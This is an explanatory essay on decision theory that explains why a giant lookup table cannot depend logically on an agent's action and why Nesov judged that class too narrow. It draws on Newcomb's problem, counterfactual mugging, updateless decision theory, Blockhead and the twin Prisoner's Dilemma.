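# Giant lookup tables in decision theory: why they cannot depend on an agent's action, and why that class is too narrow

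## Agents, worlds and tables as programs

A giant lookup table (GLUT) is a finite list that pairs every possible input with a stored output. Every output is a constant written down beforehand, so the table computes nothing. Lookup tables became part of one discussion in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among possible actions, in 2011. Vladimir Nesov mentioned them on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, during an argument about how to write a decision problem as a program. Nesov offered GLUTs as an example of a description that certainly does not depend on what an agent does, but called them too limited for a decision theory that has to cope with the real world.

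### An agent inside its world

Vladimir Slepnev (2010) gave a very simple version of that format in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent is a program, agent(), which returns a whole number that stands for an action. The world is a second program, world(), which runs agent() wherever the agent's choice makes a difference and then returns a number, the payoff. Both programs are deterministic, so each returns the same number every time it runs. The agent has access to the source code of both. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a payoff as possible, for a variety of worlds and without knowing in advance which world it will be.

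Slepnev's candidate for agent() searches for proofs of the form "if the agent does this, the payoff is that" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Wei Dai had already written decision puzzles as code in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In each puzzle, a world program calls the agent's algorithm, S, and if the puzzle includes a predictor, it also passes S to a separate prediction routine.

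In textbook problems, the agent usually stands outside the world, picks an action and receives an outcome with some value, so the world is a function that takes the action as input. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to good reasoning by agents that are part of their own environment. The first difficulty it lists is that such an agent has to optimise an environment that is not a function of this kind. Other parts of that environment may resemble the agent or react to it.

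Suppose a commuter takes the train to work on a wet Tuesday. Taking the train is her *action*, the single thing she does at one decision point. Her *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to everything she might observe, such as taking the train if the forecast is for rain and cycling if it is not. Her *decision procedure* is the way she worked out that rule, perhaps by weighing the fare against a morning in damp clothes. Her neighbour may have the same policy because he copied it from her, so they behave alike every morning although their procedures have nothing in common.

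In Slepnev's format agent() is the decision procedure written as code, and its output is the action. His agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its policy has only one line and there is no practical difference between policy and action. The difference returns as soon as an agent can see something first. (The participants in the 2011 discussion said "strategy" for policy.)

### Newcomb's problem

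Slepnev tried his format on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the closed box only if it expects one-boxing. *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, describes a predictor that has played the game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

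| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. The predictor has already either put the money in the box or left it out, and taking the second box cannot change that. By the dominance principle, an agent should take an option that does better than the other whatever else is the case.

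Comparing average payoffs gives the opposite answer. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever action the agent takes. One-boxing then yields *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing yields $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford (2010) recount that Nozick pointed out this clash between dominance and expected utility. Nozick also found that almost everyone thinks the right answer is obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over which answer it is, and many on each side think the other side is silly. Benford knew and worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the closed box.

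These people can agree about the payoffs and the predictor's record and still disagree about what "if" means in the question "what will the agent get if it takes both boxes?" A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything the action does not physically cause, including the contents of the closed box, and takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist asks what to expect on learning that the agent took both, and takes only the closed box.

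More data would not settle whether one-boxing or two-boxing is rational, because the two sides agree on the outcomes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He grants that almost all one-boxers there end up with a million dollars, while most two-boxers get $1,000. He still thinks the two-boxers chose rationally, because each got $1,000 more than they would have by one-boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory he criticises, take the same facts as a reason to call one-boxing rational.

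As a program in Slepnev's manner, with 1 for the closed box alone and 2 for both, the whole puzzle is short:

```
def world():
    closed = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    opened = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed + opened
```

The program runs agent() twice, first as the prediction and then as the choice. Because agent() is deterministic, the two runs agree, so only two of the four payoffs in the table above are possible: $1,000,000 for an agent that returns 1, and $1,000 for an agent that returns 2. This need not persuade a defender of two-boxing, since it shows only that one-boxing agents finish richer, which Schwarz already concedes. But the code does make clear that the agent's program occurs at two places in the world, which the story about boxes tends to obscure. Most people would call only one of those occurrences the agent's action.

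### What a lookup table is

The commuter's policy fits in a table of two rows, one pairing rain with the train and the other pairing dry weather with the bicycle. A printed multiplication table works the same way. A child who uses it to find 7 × 8 does no multiplying, although whoever first drew up the table presumably did. The table is called "giant" because it needs a row for every possible input, and an agent with eyes, ears and a memory has a great many possible inputs. Apart from its size, a GLUT is a very simple program. An entry such as "$1,000" neither calls agent() nor runs a disguised copy of it, which is the intuition behind Nesov's confidence that tables are safe.

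### The 2011 exchange

On 19 May 2011 Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, published "Example decision theory problem: 'Agent simulates predictor'" there. It describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later post on the same variant, quotes Gary Drescher's description of it and credits Slepnev with a formal model. Within hours of Slepnev's post, commenters were linking to *Controlling Constant Programs*, which Nesov had published on 5 September 2010. That post argues that a problem statement should not specify how the world depends on the agent's decision, and that the agent should work this out from the definitions of the agent and world programs.

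One commenter thought the new puzzle was badly posed. In their scheme, a world is a self-contained function that takes a policy and returns an outcome, and a decision theory is a function that takes a world's code and returns a policy. The predictor is part of the world, so it can run the agent's policy but cannot inspect the decision theory that produced it. The commenter argued that without this restriction, for any decision theory, however ridiculous, one could construct a problem that only that theory could win.

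Nesov replied that a function is always written in some notation, and that the agent, being part of the world, may influence what that notation denotes in ways the function's arguments don't show. He cited a version of Newcomb's problem from his own post, in which the world function takes the agent's action as an argument but gets the prediction from a separate program inside the function. A reader who considers only the argument will conclude that two-boxing is better. The commenter took the example to show that, as a matter of tidy programming, a world function shouldn't contain references to the agent.

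Nesov then asked how anyone could know that a given piece of code contains none. He was worried about *logical dependence*, a tie between the results of two computations that holds by logic, whether or not one physically causes the other. He had the impression that no algorithm could detect it, but he gave no proof.

He allowed that one could avoid the problem by using only descriptions known not to depend on the agent's action, such as giant lookup tables (GLUTs), but he had two objections to this restriction.

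He said the class is too restrictive for an "FAI-grade" decision theory, meaning one good enough to build into a "friendly AI", a hypothetical, very powerful machine that reliably acts for people's good. Such a machine would have to handle the actual world, which contains processes that are still computing, rather than a finished table. Some of those processes may be predicting what the machine will do.

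Nesov's other objection was that the process that specifies the table could itself depend logically on the agent's action, even if no entry in the finished table does. He suggested that in a strange enough thought experiment, the agent inside might control how the experiment is set up.

Newcomb's problem is a concrete example of the worry about authorship. Once the predictor has filled the closed box or left it empty, the agent faces a table with two rows. If the box contains the million, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, they pay $0 and $1,000. Each table consists of constants, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both, which is the dominance argument. But the predictor chose which table the agent would face by working out what the agent would do.

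A reader can accept one of Nesov's objections without the other. Someone who sides with Schwarz may agree that tables are far too small for the real world but see nothing wrong with a table whose author studied the agent first. On this view, the entries are already fixed when the agent chooses, so the agent should take the larger one. A one-boxer would consider the table's history the most important fact about it.

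### Three roles for a table

Nesov was discussing tables that describe a world. A table can also stand in for other parts of a decision problem, and what is true of it in one role may not be true in another.

A lookup table can be the agent's own policy, listing an action for each observation. In Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, this table has a single row, such as "take the closed box". The agent doesn't deliberate when the boxes arrive. Any deliberation was done by whoever filled in the row, and a predictor only has to read that row to predict the agent's choice.

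A table can also replace another party. A predictor might use a printed list of names with "fill" or "leave empty" beside each one, and a chess opponent might answer every opening move from a book. Only the other party's replies are constants in these cases. The agent can still reason about its choice for as long as it likes, and the world program still computes the payoffs.

Finally, the table can be the entire world function, listing a payoff for each action, or for each policy if the agent observes something first. Nesov's remark was about this use of a table. The payoff varies with the action, because the action selects the row, but the list of rows does not. Nesov took this list, the function itself, to be independent of the agent. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the list would have two rows, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Writing those rows assumes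 that the prediction matches the action. A causal decision theorist who regarded the contents of the closed box as settled would write one of two other tables, depending on whether the box was full, and would not know which was correct.

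## How a table stores a policy, and how large it grows

The commuter's table has two rows because she sees one forecast and makes one choice. Suppose she plans ten working days in advance and lets each morning's choice depend on every forecast so far. She might cycle on a dry morning unless the previous three were also dry and her legs need a rest. Her table now needs a row for every sequence of forecasts she could have seen by any of the ten mornings.

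Such a sequence is an *observation history*, the ordered list of everything the agent has observed up to the moment it acts. A policy table has one row for each possible observation history and one action in each row. The agent's past actions need no column, because anyone who has the table and the forecasts can look up what the commuter did on Monday.

### Counting the rows

Suppose the agent makes one of *k* possible observations at each step, acts straight afterwards, and continues for *T* steps. There are *k* histories of length one, *k*^2 of length two, and so on, so the number of rows is

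```
R = k + k^2 + ... + k^T
```

Each row can hold any of the *m* possible actions, whatever the other rows contain, so a table with *R* rows can be filled in *m*^*R* ways, and each is a different policy.

On each of ten mornings, the commuter sees one of two forecasts and chooses between two ways of getting to work. Her table has 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, slightly more than half of them for the last morning. She has 2^2046 tables to choose from, or about 10^616. If the rows are in an agreed order, each needs only one bit, so any one table fits in 256 bytes. She will use ten rows over the ten days, and the other 2,036 are for sequences of forecasts that don't occur.

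Textbooks on artificial intelligence present the same construction as a first attempt that fails. Lecture slides from Drake University call the policy an "agent function" and any program that implements it an "agent program". Alex's Notes, a set of online notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, give the formula above and put the table for chess at 10^150 entries. An agent with a camera would need a far larger table. At the first step alone, a camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can deliver 256^1,000,000 different pictures, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

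A rule such as "cycle when it is dry, unless the last three days were dry" takes up the same space whether it covers ten mornings or ten thousand. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows how much space a table can need, using the example of a black box tested on 100 inputs of a billion bits each. If the outputs are equally long, a table with everything written out needs at least 200 billion bits. Short codes for the entries reduce this, but with *N* inputs and *N* outputs, all different, even the best code needs 2*N* × log2(2*N*) bits. The table therefore grows with every added input, while the program that computes the answers stays the same length.

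The post still counts the compressed version as a table, because one can point to the part that stores each pair. Strictly speaking, though, the decoder is a program, so only an uncompressed table does no computation. One reader objected that lookup and computation lie on a spectrum, since a program can do some arithmetic on its input and then look up the result. The author agreed that such hybrids exist but thought the distinction still held, because the arithmetic in a hybrid captures something about the function.

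### A table for the whole world

The number of rows a table of the world needs depends on what the world responds to. If the commuter's payoff depends only on the weather and on what she actually did, the table needs only one row for each combination of ten forecasts and ten journeys. That is 4^10, or 1,048,576 rows, the most an Excel worksheet can hold.

Now suppose her employer can predict her, and pays a bonus based on what she *would* have done in a week of unbroken rain. Two policies that led to the same journeys in the same weather may earn different amounts, because they differ in rows she never consulted. An employer who can read one such row can read them all, and can make the bonus depend on any combination of them, so in general the world table needs a row for every policy. The last column below gives the number of policies, which is also the number of rows in the world table.

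| Mornings | Rows in one policy table | Policies, and so rows in the world table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 10^616 |

Each extra morning roughly doubles the number of rows in the policy table, and it squares the number of policies and then multiplies the result by four. The world table therefore grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its size has an exponent that grows exponentially with the number of mornings. With eight mornings, it has more rows than the usual estimate of 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

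A cleverer search does not help unless the agent assumes something about the world. For any policy, there is a possible world in which that policy earns a high reward and every other policy earns a low one. An example is an employer who rewards only complete obedience to a secret handbook, including its rules for circumstances that never arise. In such a world, an agent that tries a thousand policies and fails with all of them learns almost nothing about which one would succeed. To do well without trying every policy, an agent has to assume that its world belongs to a narrower class, in which the reward for one policy is evidence about the rewards for others.

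So size alone would rule out a written-out world table for any realistic agent that others can predict. Nesov's complaint would apply even if storage were unlimited.

### Machines that converse by lookup

Philosophers of mind argued about giant lookup tables long before anyone on LessWrong did, in debates over the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a very simple machine could pass if it had an astronomically large table of possible conversations. The philosopher Ned Block worked out the idea in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and the machine is now usually called Blockhead.

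Block notes that people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In principle, a large, well-funded team could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the judge replies, the machine repeats the search using all three sentences.

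Block also describes a version that stores a tree, with exactly one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. This is a policy table as defined above, where the observation history is everything the judge has typed so far. The random version is not quite a policy table, because the same history can lead to different replies.

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces that behaviour. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami disputed this reasoning and argued that the machine falls short in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes.

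Decision theory can use Block's argument that the construction isn't limited to typed conversation. An intelligent being could have senses that deliver only finitely many distinct signals, like a film camera that records black and white dots. In a finite time, it could receive only finitely many sequences of signals, so programmers could list them all and build a table equivalent to anything the being might do over a lifetime. Block claims only that this is possible in principle, and he concedes that a reader may find this sense of "possible" a bit strange.

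### Universal plans

In the late 1980s some artificial intelligence researchers proposed controlling robots with something like such a table. Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a scheme in which designers work out beforehand what a robot should do in every situation. The robot then only has to read its sensors and find the matching entry. The appeal was speed and robustness. In Schoppers's example, a baby occasionally knocks over the blocks a robot is stacking. The robot does not need to stop and replan, because it already has an answer for every arrangement of the blocks.

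In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued that universal plans could not work on problems of an interesting size. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to primitive actions, which are actions a robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" does not count. With *n* sensors that each read on or off, there are 2^*n* situations. If the robot has *a* primitive actions and may trigger any combination of them, it has 2^*a* possible responses to each situation, which makes (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) universal plans.

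He then counted the electronic circuits that could hold such a plan. A logic gate with two inputs comes in 16 types, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate, so *g* gates can form at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) different circuits. Each circuit implements at most one plan, so giving every plan a circuit requires at least as many circuits as plans. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan needs on the order of 2^*n* gates. His inequality gives a somewhat smaller number, roughly 2^*n* divided by a multiple of *n*, but a robot with 100 sensors and a single action would still need more than 10^27 gates. Using coarser actions does not help, because the same count applies even to a circuit that only decides *whether* to act.

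The argument is about typical plans, and a useful plan may be far from typical. Ginsberg accepted this but said Schoppers needed to show that the plans robots need are the compressible ones, and he was pessimistic about that. One of his examples is stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Nils Nilsson wrote a compact universal plan for the task, but he gave the robot special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. In Ginsberg's view, Nilsson had moved the planning into the sensors. Ginsberg also asked what a person would do if the baby kept moving the same block. The person might carry both blocks over together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice could depend on whose baby it was.

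Ginsberg did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones. He also noticed that his count seemed to be a problem for ordinary planning programs too, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. His only answer was that people solve such problems by figuring out what to do, so a machine might too, if the environment is regular enough.

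### Why choose a whole table at all

Decision theorists still write as if an agent could pick one complete table out of 10^616. They treat the table as a mathematical function from observation histories to actions, so it doesn't have to be written out. Their question is whether an agent should evaluate individual actions or whole functions.

In ordinary problems it makes no difference. Let *x* be what the agent observes, *y* its action, *f*(*x*, *y*) the payoff and *g* a table that assigns an action to each observation. As long as the probabilities of the observations do not depend on the table,

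```
max over g of E[ f(x, g(x)) ]  =  E[ max over y of f(x, y) ]
```

where E is the average over observations. The left side is the best an agent can do by fixing its whole table beforehand, and the right side is what it gets by waiting to see *x* and then taking the best action. The best table is simply the one with the best action in every row, so the commuter may as well look at the sky each morning and save herself 2,036 decisions.

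The equation fails when the payoff in one situation depends on the row for another. An example is *counterfactual mugging*, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes as a short program. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads.

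| Row for heads | Ends with, on heads | Ends with, on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, the table with "give $100" in it is far better. After heads, an agent that updates in the usual way treats tails as something that did not happen, and it keeps its money. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this as *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent would choose differently in advance from how it chooses in the moment. Both causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay when the time comes, though both would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them early enough. (For a causal decision theorist this means before Omega has studied her.)

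Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes the inconsistency by never discarding the branches that did not occur. The agent follows the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. If Alice is a causal decision theorist, she lets it go, and Bob will steal if he foresees this. An updateless Alice keeps the row of her table in which she responds to theft by hunting him down, because she will rarely have to use it if Bob believes it is there.

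Some will deny that this is a gain. The agent that has seen heads hands over $100 knowing it will get nothing in return. Someone who shares Schwarz's view of Newcomb's problem can accept that agents with the generous table do better on average and still deny that paying is rational after the coin has landed heads. Consistency over time is a benefit only to someone who thinks the judgement made before the toss should override the one made after it.

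Wei Dai's first version, which others later called UDT 1.0, chose the best output for each input separately, as judged by the prior. He found that this can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself, and in February 2010 he published a fix, UDT 1.1, which chooses the entire table of inputs and outputs and then follows it.

An example from LessWrong shows the difference. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent has seen heads and thinks there is a probability *q* that its tails row contains "$10", whatever it does now. Asking for $10 is worth 10*q* dollars and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so it asks for $10 whenever *q* is above two thirds. If it reasons the same way about tails, both rows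 contain "$10", as it expected. UDT 1.1 compares the four complete tables, worth $10, $0, $0 and $20, and picks the one worth $20.

Wei Dai's example has two identical agents that receive different inputs and must give different outputs. It does not help either agent to reason that its twin will do the same thing. A table can assign a different output to each input. Two tables do this equally well, but identical programs will break the tie the same way and so choose the same table. An agent using UDT 1.0 could also get this right without choosing a table if it had the right beliefs about its twin, but having those beliefs would amount to already knowing the table.

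A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an agent should ask what its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have written in a giant lookup table with the best output for every possible input. The agent should then return the entry for the input it has received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The agent doesn't have to store the table, but finding one entry of the best table may still require considering the others, as the $10 and $20 rows show.

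### What the table leaves out

In an early discussion of updateless reasoning, before the 2011 exchange, Nesov compared it to a GLUT and called not updating a "simplified denotational behemoth" of the same kind. A denotational description gives the right output for each input without showing how to arrive at it. An agent that never updates has to weigh every response to every history it might have met, as though it were filling in the whole table. Ordinary probabilistic reasoning is manageable because it exploits structure to break a huge distribution into small parts and drop whatever the evidence has made irrelevant. Nesov thought that, under a workable theory, an agent would have to update where it could and hold back only the knowledge that its counterparts elsewhere do not share.

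Filling in the table also takes knowledge beyond the forecasts that index it. To choose between the train and the bicycle for a wet Thursday, the commuter needs to know how much she minds damp clothes and how her employer responds to lateness. An artificial agent may have to run long calculations to get such information. The results affect its choice just as observations do, but the table has no rows for them. Adding a row for every possible result of every calculation would make the table far larger, and the agent would need still more calculations to fill it.

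The finished table contains only actions. To choose between tables, the agent must know what outcome each would produce. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which forms beliefs about the results of computations. Wei Dai said that how to build one was an unsolved problem. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the payment on tails depends on the prediction routine, Omega_Predict, whose code he does not show. If the routine predicts correctly, changing the heads row from "refuse" to "give $100" raises the agent's average from $100 to $5,050. If the routine ignores the agent, the same change costs the agent $50 on average. The row is identical in both cases, so the agent has to infer the row's value from Omega_Predict's code.

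## Why a literal table cannot depend on the agent's decision

The generous row in counterfactual mugging is worth having only if Omega's prediction depends on the agent. It is hard to say what "depends" could mean in Slepnev's format, because agent() and world() take no input and return the same value every time. Nesov discusses this puzzle in *Controlling Constant Programs*. If the code of world() already fixes the payoff, the agent seems to have nothing left to decide.

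His answer relies on the agent not yet knowing what either program will return. The agent can have the source code of both and still not have finished working out their outputs. It usually cannot prove the statement "agent() returns 1", but it can make the statement true by returning 1. If it has already proved that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000, then returning 1 also makes the payoff $1,000,000.

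In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent can prove two statements of this kind:

```
agent() = 1  implies  world() = 1000000
agent() = 2  implies  world() = 1000
```

The agent will take only one of these actions, so one of the two statements is about something that never happens. The agent doesn't know which until it acts. Nesov calls the pair a "moral argument" for one-boxing, though it has nothing to do with ethics.

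### Defining dependence by proof

The same pair can serve as a definition. Take any program W that needs no input, and a reasoner who is trying to prove things about it. W *depends logically* on the agent, for this reasoner, if the reasoner can prove

```
agent() = 1  implies  W() = u
agent() = 2  implies  W() = v
```

with *u* and *v* different, and cannot refute either "agent() = 1" or "agent() = 2". To refute a statement is to prove that it is false. The reasoner will often be the agent itself.

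A single implication between two players' actions would not show that one depends on the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes CIMCIC, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other. But CIMCIC also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Any statement implies that this opponent cooperates, because it does so regardless, so CIMCIC finds its proof even though the opponent's move does not depend on its own. This opponent would fail the test if CIMCIC also had to prove that its defection implies the opponent's defection.

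The condition about refuting needs to be stated more carefully. Suppose the reasoner uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. If agent() returns 1, the reasoner could, given enough time, follow the program to the end, prove that it returns 1, and so refute "agent() = 2". Every deterministic agent that reaches a decision would then fail the condition, and nothing would depend on any of them.

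So the definition is useful only for a reasoner with limits. In *notion of preference in ambient control*, the sequel to his post, Nesov distinguishes between what the agent's axioms imply and what the agent proves before it has to act. The agent might stop after a fixed number of proof steps, at a deadline, or once it has proved one of certain statements. An onlooker with more time may know the agent's choice while the agent is still deliberating. In that case, the payoff depends on the agent from the agent's point of view but not from the onlooker's.

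### The proof for a table

Suppose the commuter's employer gives up predicting her and prints a list of bonuses instead. Her January bonus comes from this program:

```
bonuses = {"January": 1000, "February": 500}

def W():
    return bonuses["January"]
```

It is easy to show that W() does not depend on what she does.

1. The reasoner reads the January entry, which proves that W() = 1,000.
2. Suppose W() did depend on the agent. The reasoner could then prove that action 1 implies W() = *u* and that action 2 implies W() = *v*, with *u* and *v* different. They cannot both be 1,000. Say that *v* is 500. (If *u* is the odd one out, the argument is the same with the actions swapped.)
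3. If the agent takes action 2, W() returns 500 according to the implication and 1,000 according to the entry. W() cannot return both, so the reasoner has proved that the agent does not take action 2.
4. The definition requires that the reasoner cannot refute either action. So W() does not depend on the agent.

Step 3 takes a few lines of proof, so the argument assumes that the reasoner has that many left after reading the entry. The reasoner can still prove implications about W(), but they all have the same conclusion, so cycling and taking the train each imply a bonus of $1,000.

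This argument is a reconstruction, because Nesov gave no proof in the 2011 exchange. He came closest to one in *notion of preference in ambient control*, where he considers an agent that knows the outcome is 1,000 and then proves that action 1 leads to 500. Action 1 then implies a contradiction, which in standard logic implies everything, including an outcome of 100,000. The agent takes action 1 to get the 100,000, which makes the contradiction true. Since that is impossible, a consistent agent with time left can't have proved both statements. Nesov adds in passing that if an agent can obtain the value of the outcome, its choice of action does not control that outcome.

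His argument assumes that the agent takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The reconstruction doesn't need this assumption, so it also applies to an outsider who is only studying the agent.

### Tables that take the action as input

The bonus program picks its row by the month. A program can also pick its row by the agent's action, as with the two-row list for Newcomb's problem:

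```
payoffs = {1: 1000000, 2: 1000}

def W():
    return payoffs[agent()]
```

Here W() depends explicitly on the agent, because the code passes the action to the table, and reading the two rows is enough to prove both implications. The individual entries are still independent of the action. The second row contains 1,000 whether or not the agent ever selects it, and the proof applies to that row just as it does to the January bonus.

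So the proof rules out only implicit dependence. It shows that no entry can contain a hidden copy of the agent, which is all that Nesov's remark requires. The proof also starts from the finished entries and does not depend on how they were produced, even if someone copied them from the agent.

An agent in Slepnev's format looks for a correct list of this kind, which Nesov calls a utility function in his sequel. The list must give a definite payoff for every possible action, and the agent must be able to prove that the entry for its actual action, whichever that turns out to be, equals the actual payoff. Nesov shows by the same reasoning as in step 3 that there can be only one such list. If an agent had proved two lists correct and they disagreed about some action, it could prove that it doesn't take that action.

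A causal decision theorist's list of payoffs for a full closed box gives the right payoff for an agent that one-boxes. But the agent could not have proved the list correct beforehand, because the list gives $1,001,000 for two-boxing, and the agent can prove that two-boxing implies a payoff of $1,000.

### Other programs with provable values

The argument works even if W is not a table, because it needs only a proof that W() equals some number. If W is a program that adds 6,288 and 1,048, the reasoner can do the sum, get 7,336 and continue from step 2. A table is just about the easiest case, since the proof only requires looking up an entry.

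*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example where the amount of work matters. A player called FairBot cooperates if it can find a proof, within a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Another player, CooperateBot, always cooperates, and it is so simple that FairBot needs only a modest limit to find a proof of this. With an even lower limit, FairBot cannot find the proof and defects, although CooperateBot's code has not changed.

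At the other extreme, suppose the employer sets the bonus by a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed. The commuter cannot prove what the bonus will be, so step 1 fails. That failure does not show that the bonus depends on her, because she would have to prove two implications with different conclusions, and nothing about pi lets her do that. A limited reasoner may therefore be unable to prove either that a program is constant or that it depends on the reasoner's action.

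Some programs change from dependent to constant as the reasoner gets stronger. For example, an agent that can compute its predictor's forecast can prove what is in the closed box, and the contents are then as fixed for that agent as a printed bonus.

### When the reasoner already knows the action

The proof places a table in the world, but the definition breaks down if the agent itself is a table. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. A proof search is supposed to find the best action for an agent whose whole program is "return Low". The search starts with the highest payoff and looks for any action that provably leads to it.

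Suppose the search checks Med before High. The agent's code shows that it never returns Med, so "the agent returns Med" is false. A false statement implies everything, so "if the agent returns Med, the payoff is 3" is a theorem. The search reports Med as the best action, although Med's payoff is 2.

Logicians call such an implication *vacuous*. It is true only because its first half is false, so the search could equally well have proved that Med yields 1, or a million. The same problem can affect more complex agents. Soares and Fallenstein note that it can occur whenever an action is provably not taken, and the spurious proofs in *Embedded Agency* come from the same rule of logic.

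This is why the definition excludes any action that the reasoner can refute. As a result, if an agent always returns Low, we can never say under this definition that a payoff depends on its action, even when the world program plainly gives a higher payoff for High. We could compare this agent with a different one that returns High, but comparing two programs doesn't help an agent decide what its own program will return.

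### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The definition has its clearest use when the other party is a copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, open with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two reason in the same way and know that they do. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, so neither choice causes the other. The agent's payoffs are as follows:

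| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing that the two problems have the same structure.

Consider two possible opponents, the first of which is a table with one row:

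```
def table():
    return "cooperate"

def twin():
    return agent()
```

The table's entry is "cooperate", so the agent gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. If the entry were "defect", she would get nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. Defecting earns her $1,000 more either way, so she doesn't need to read the entry. The entry does not depend on her action, so she can hold it fixed while she compares her options.

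Against the twin, the agent can prove that twin() returns "cooperate" if she cooperates and "defect" if she defects. The twin's move depends on hers, so only two cells of the payoff table are possible. Cooperating pays $1,000,000 and defecting pays $1,000.

A proof search can make this distinction without anyone identifying the twin. Soares and Fallenstein work through an example using the same game with smaller payoffs. The search first tries to prove that some action leads to the highest payoff, which goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. It finds no proof, because the twin always does the same as the agent. It then tries the next-highest payoff, for mutual cooperation, proves that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". If the opponent is the table above, the search proves that defecting leads to the highest payoff and returns "defect".

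Causal decision theorists defect in both cases. They hold the twin's move fixed, as they do the contents of the closed box, so defecting is worth $1,000 more however likely the twin is to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that this treats the twin's move as able to differ from the agent's, which is logically impossible. They acknowledge that many decision theorists, including Lewis, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce, still consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy. Anyone who sides with Joyce can accept the definition of logical dependence but deny that such dependence should affect the choice.

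Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case in which causal decision theory gives the right answer. Suppose a programmer can edit the agent after somebody has copied it but before it acts. The programmer should make the agent defect, because the copy still runs the old code. The edit changes the agent's move but not the copy's, just as it would if the copy were a lookup table.

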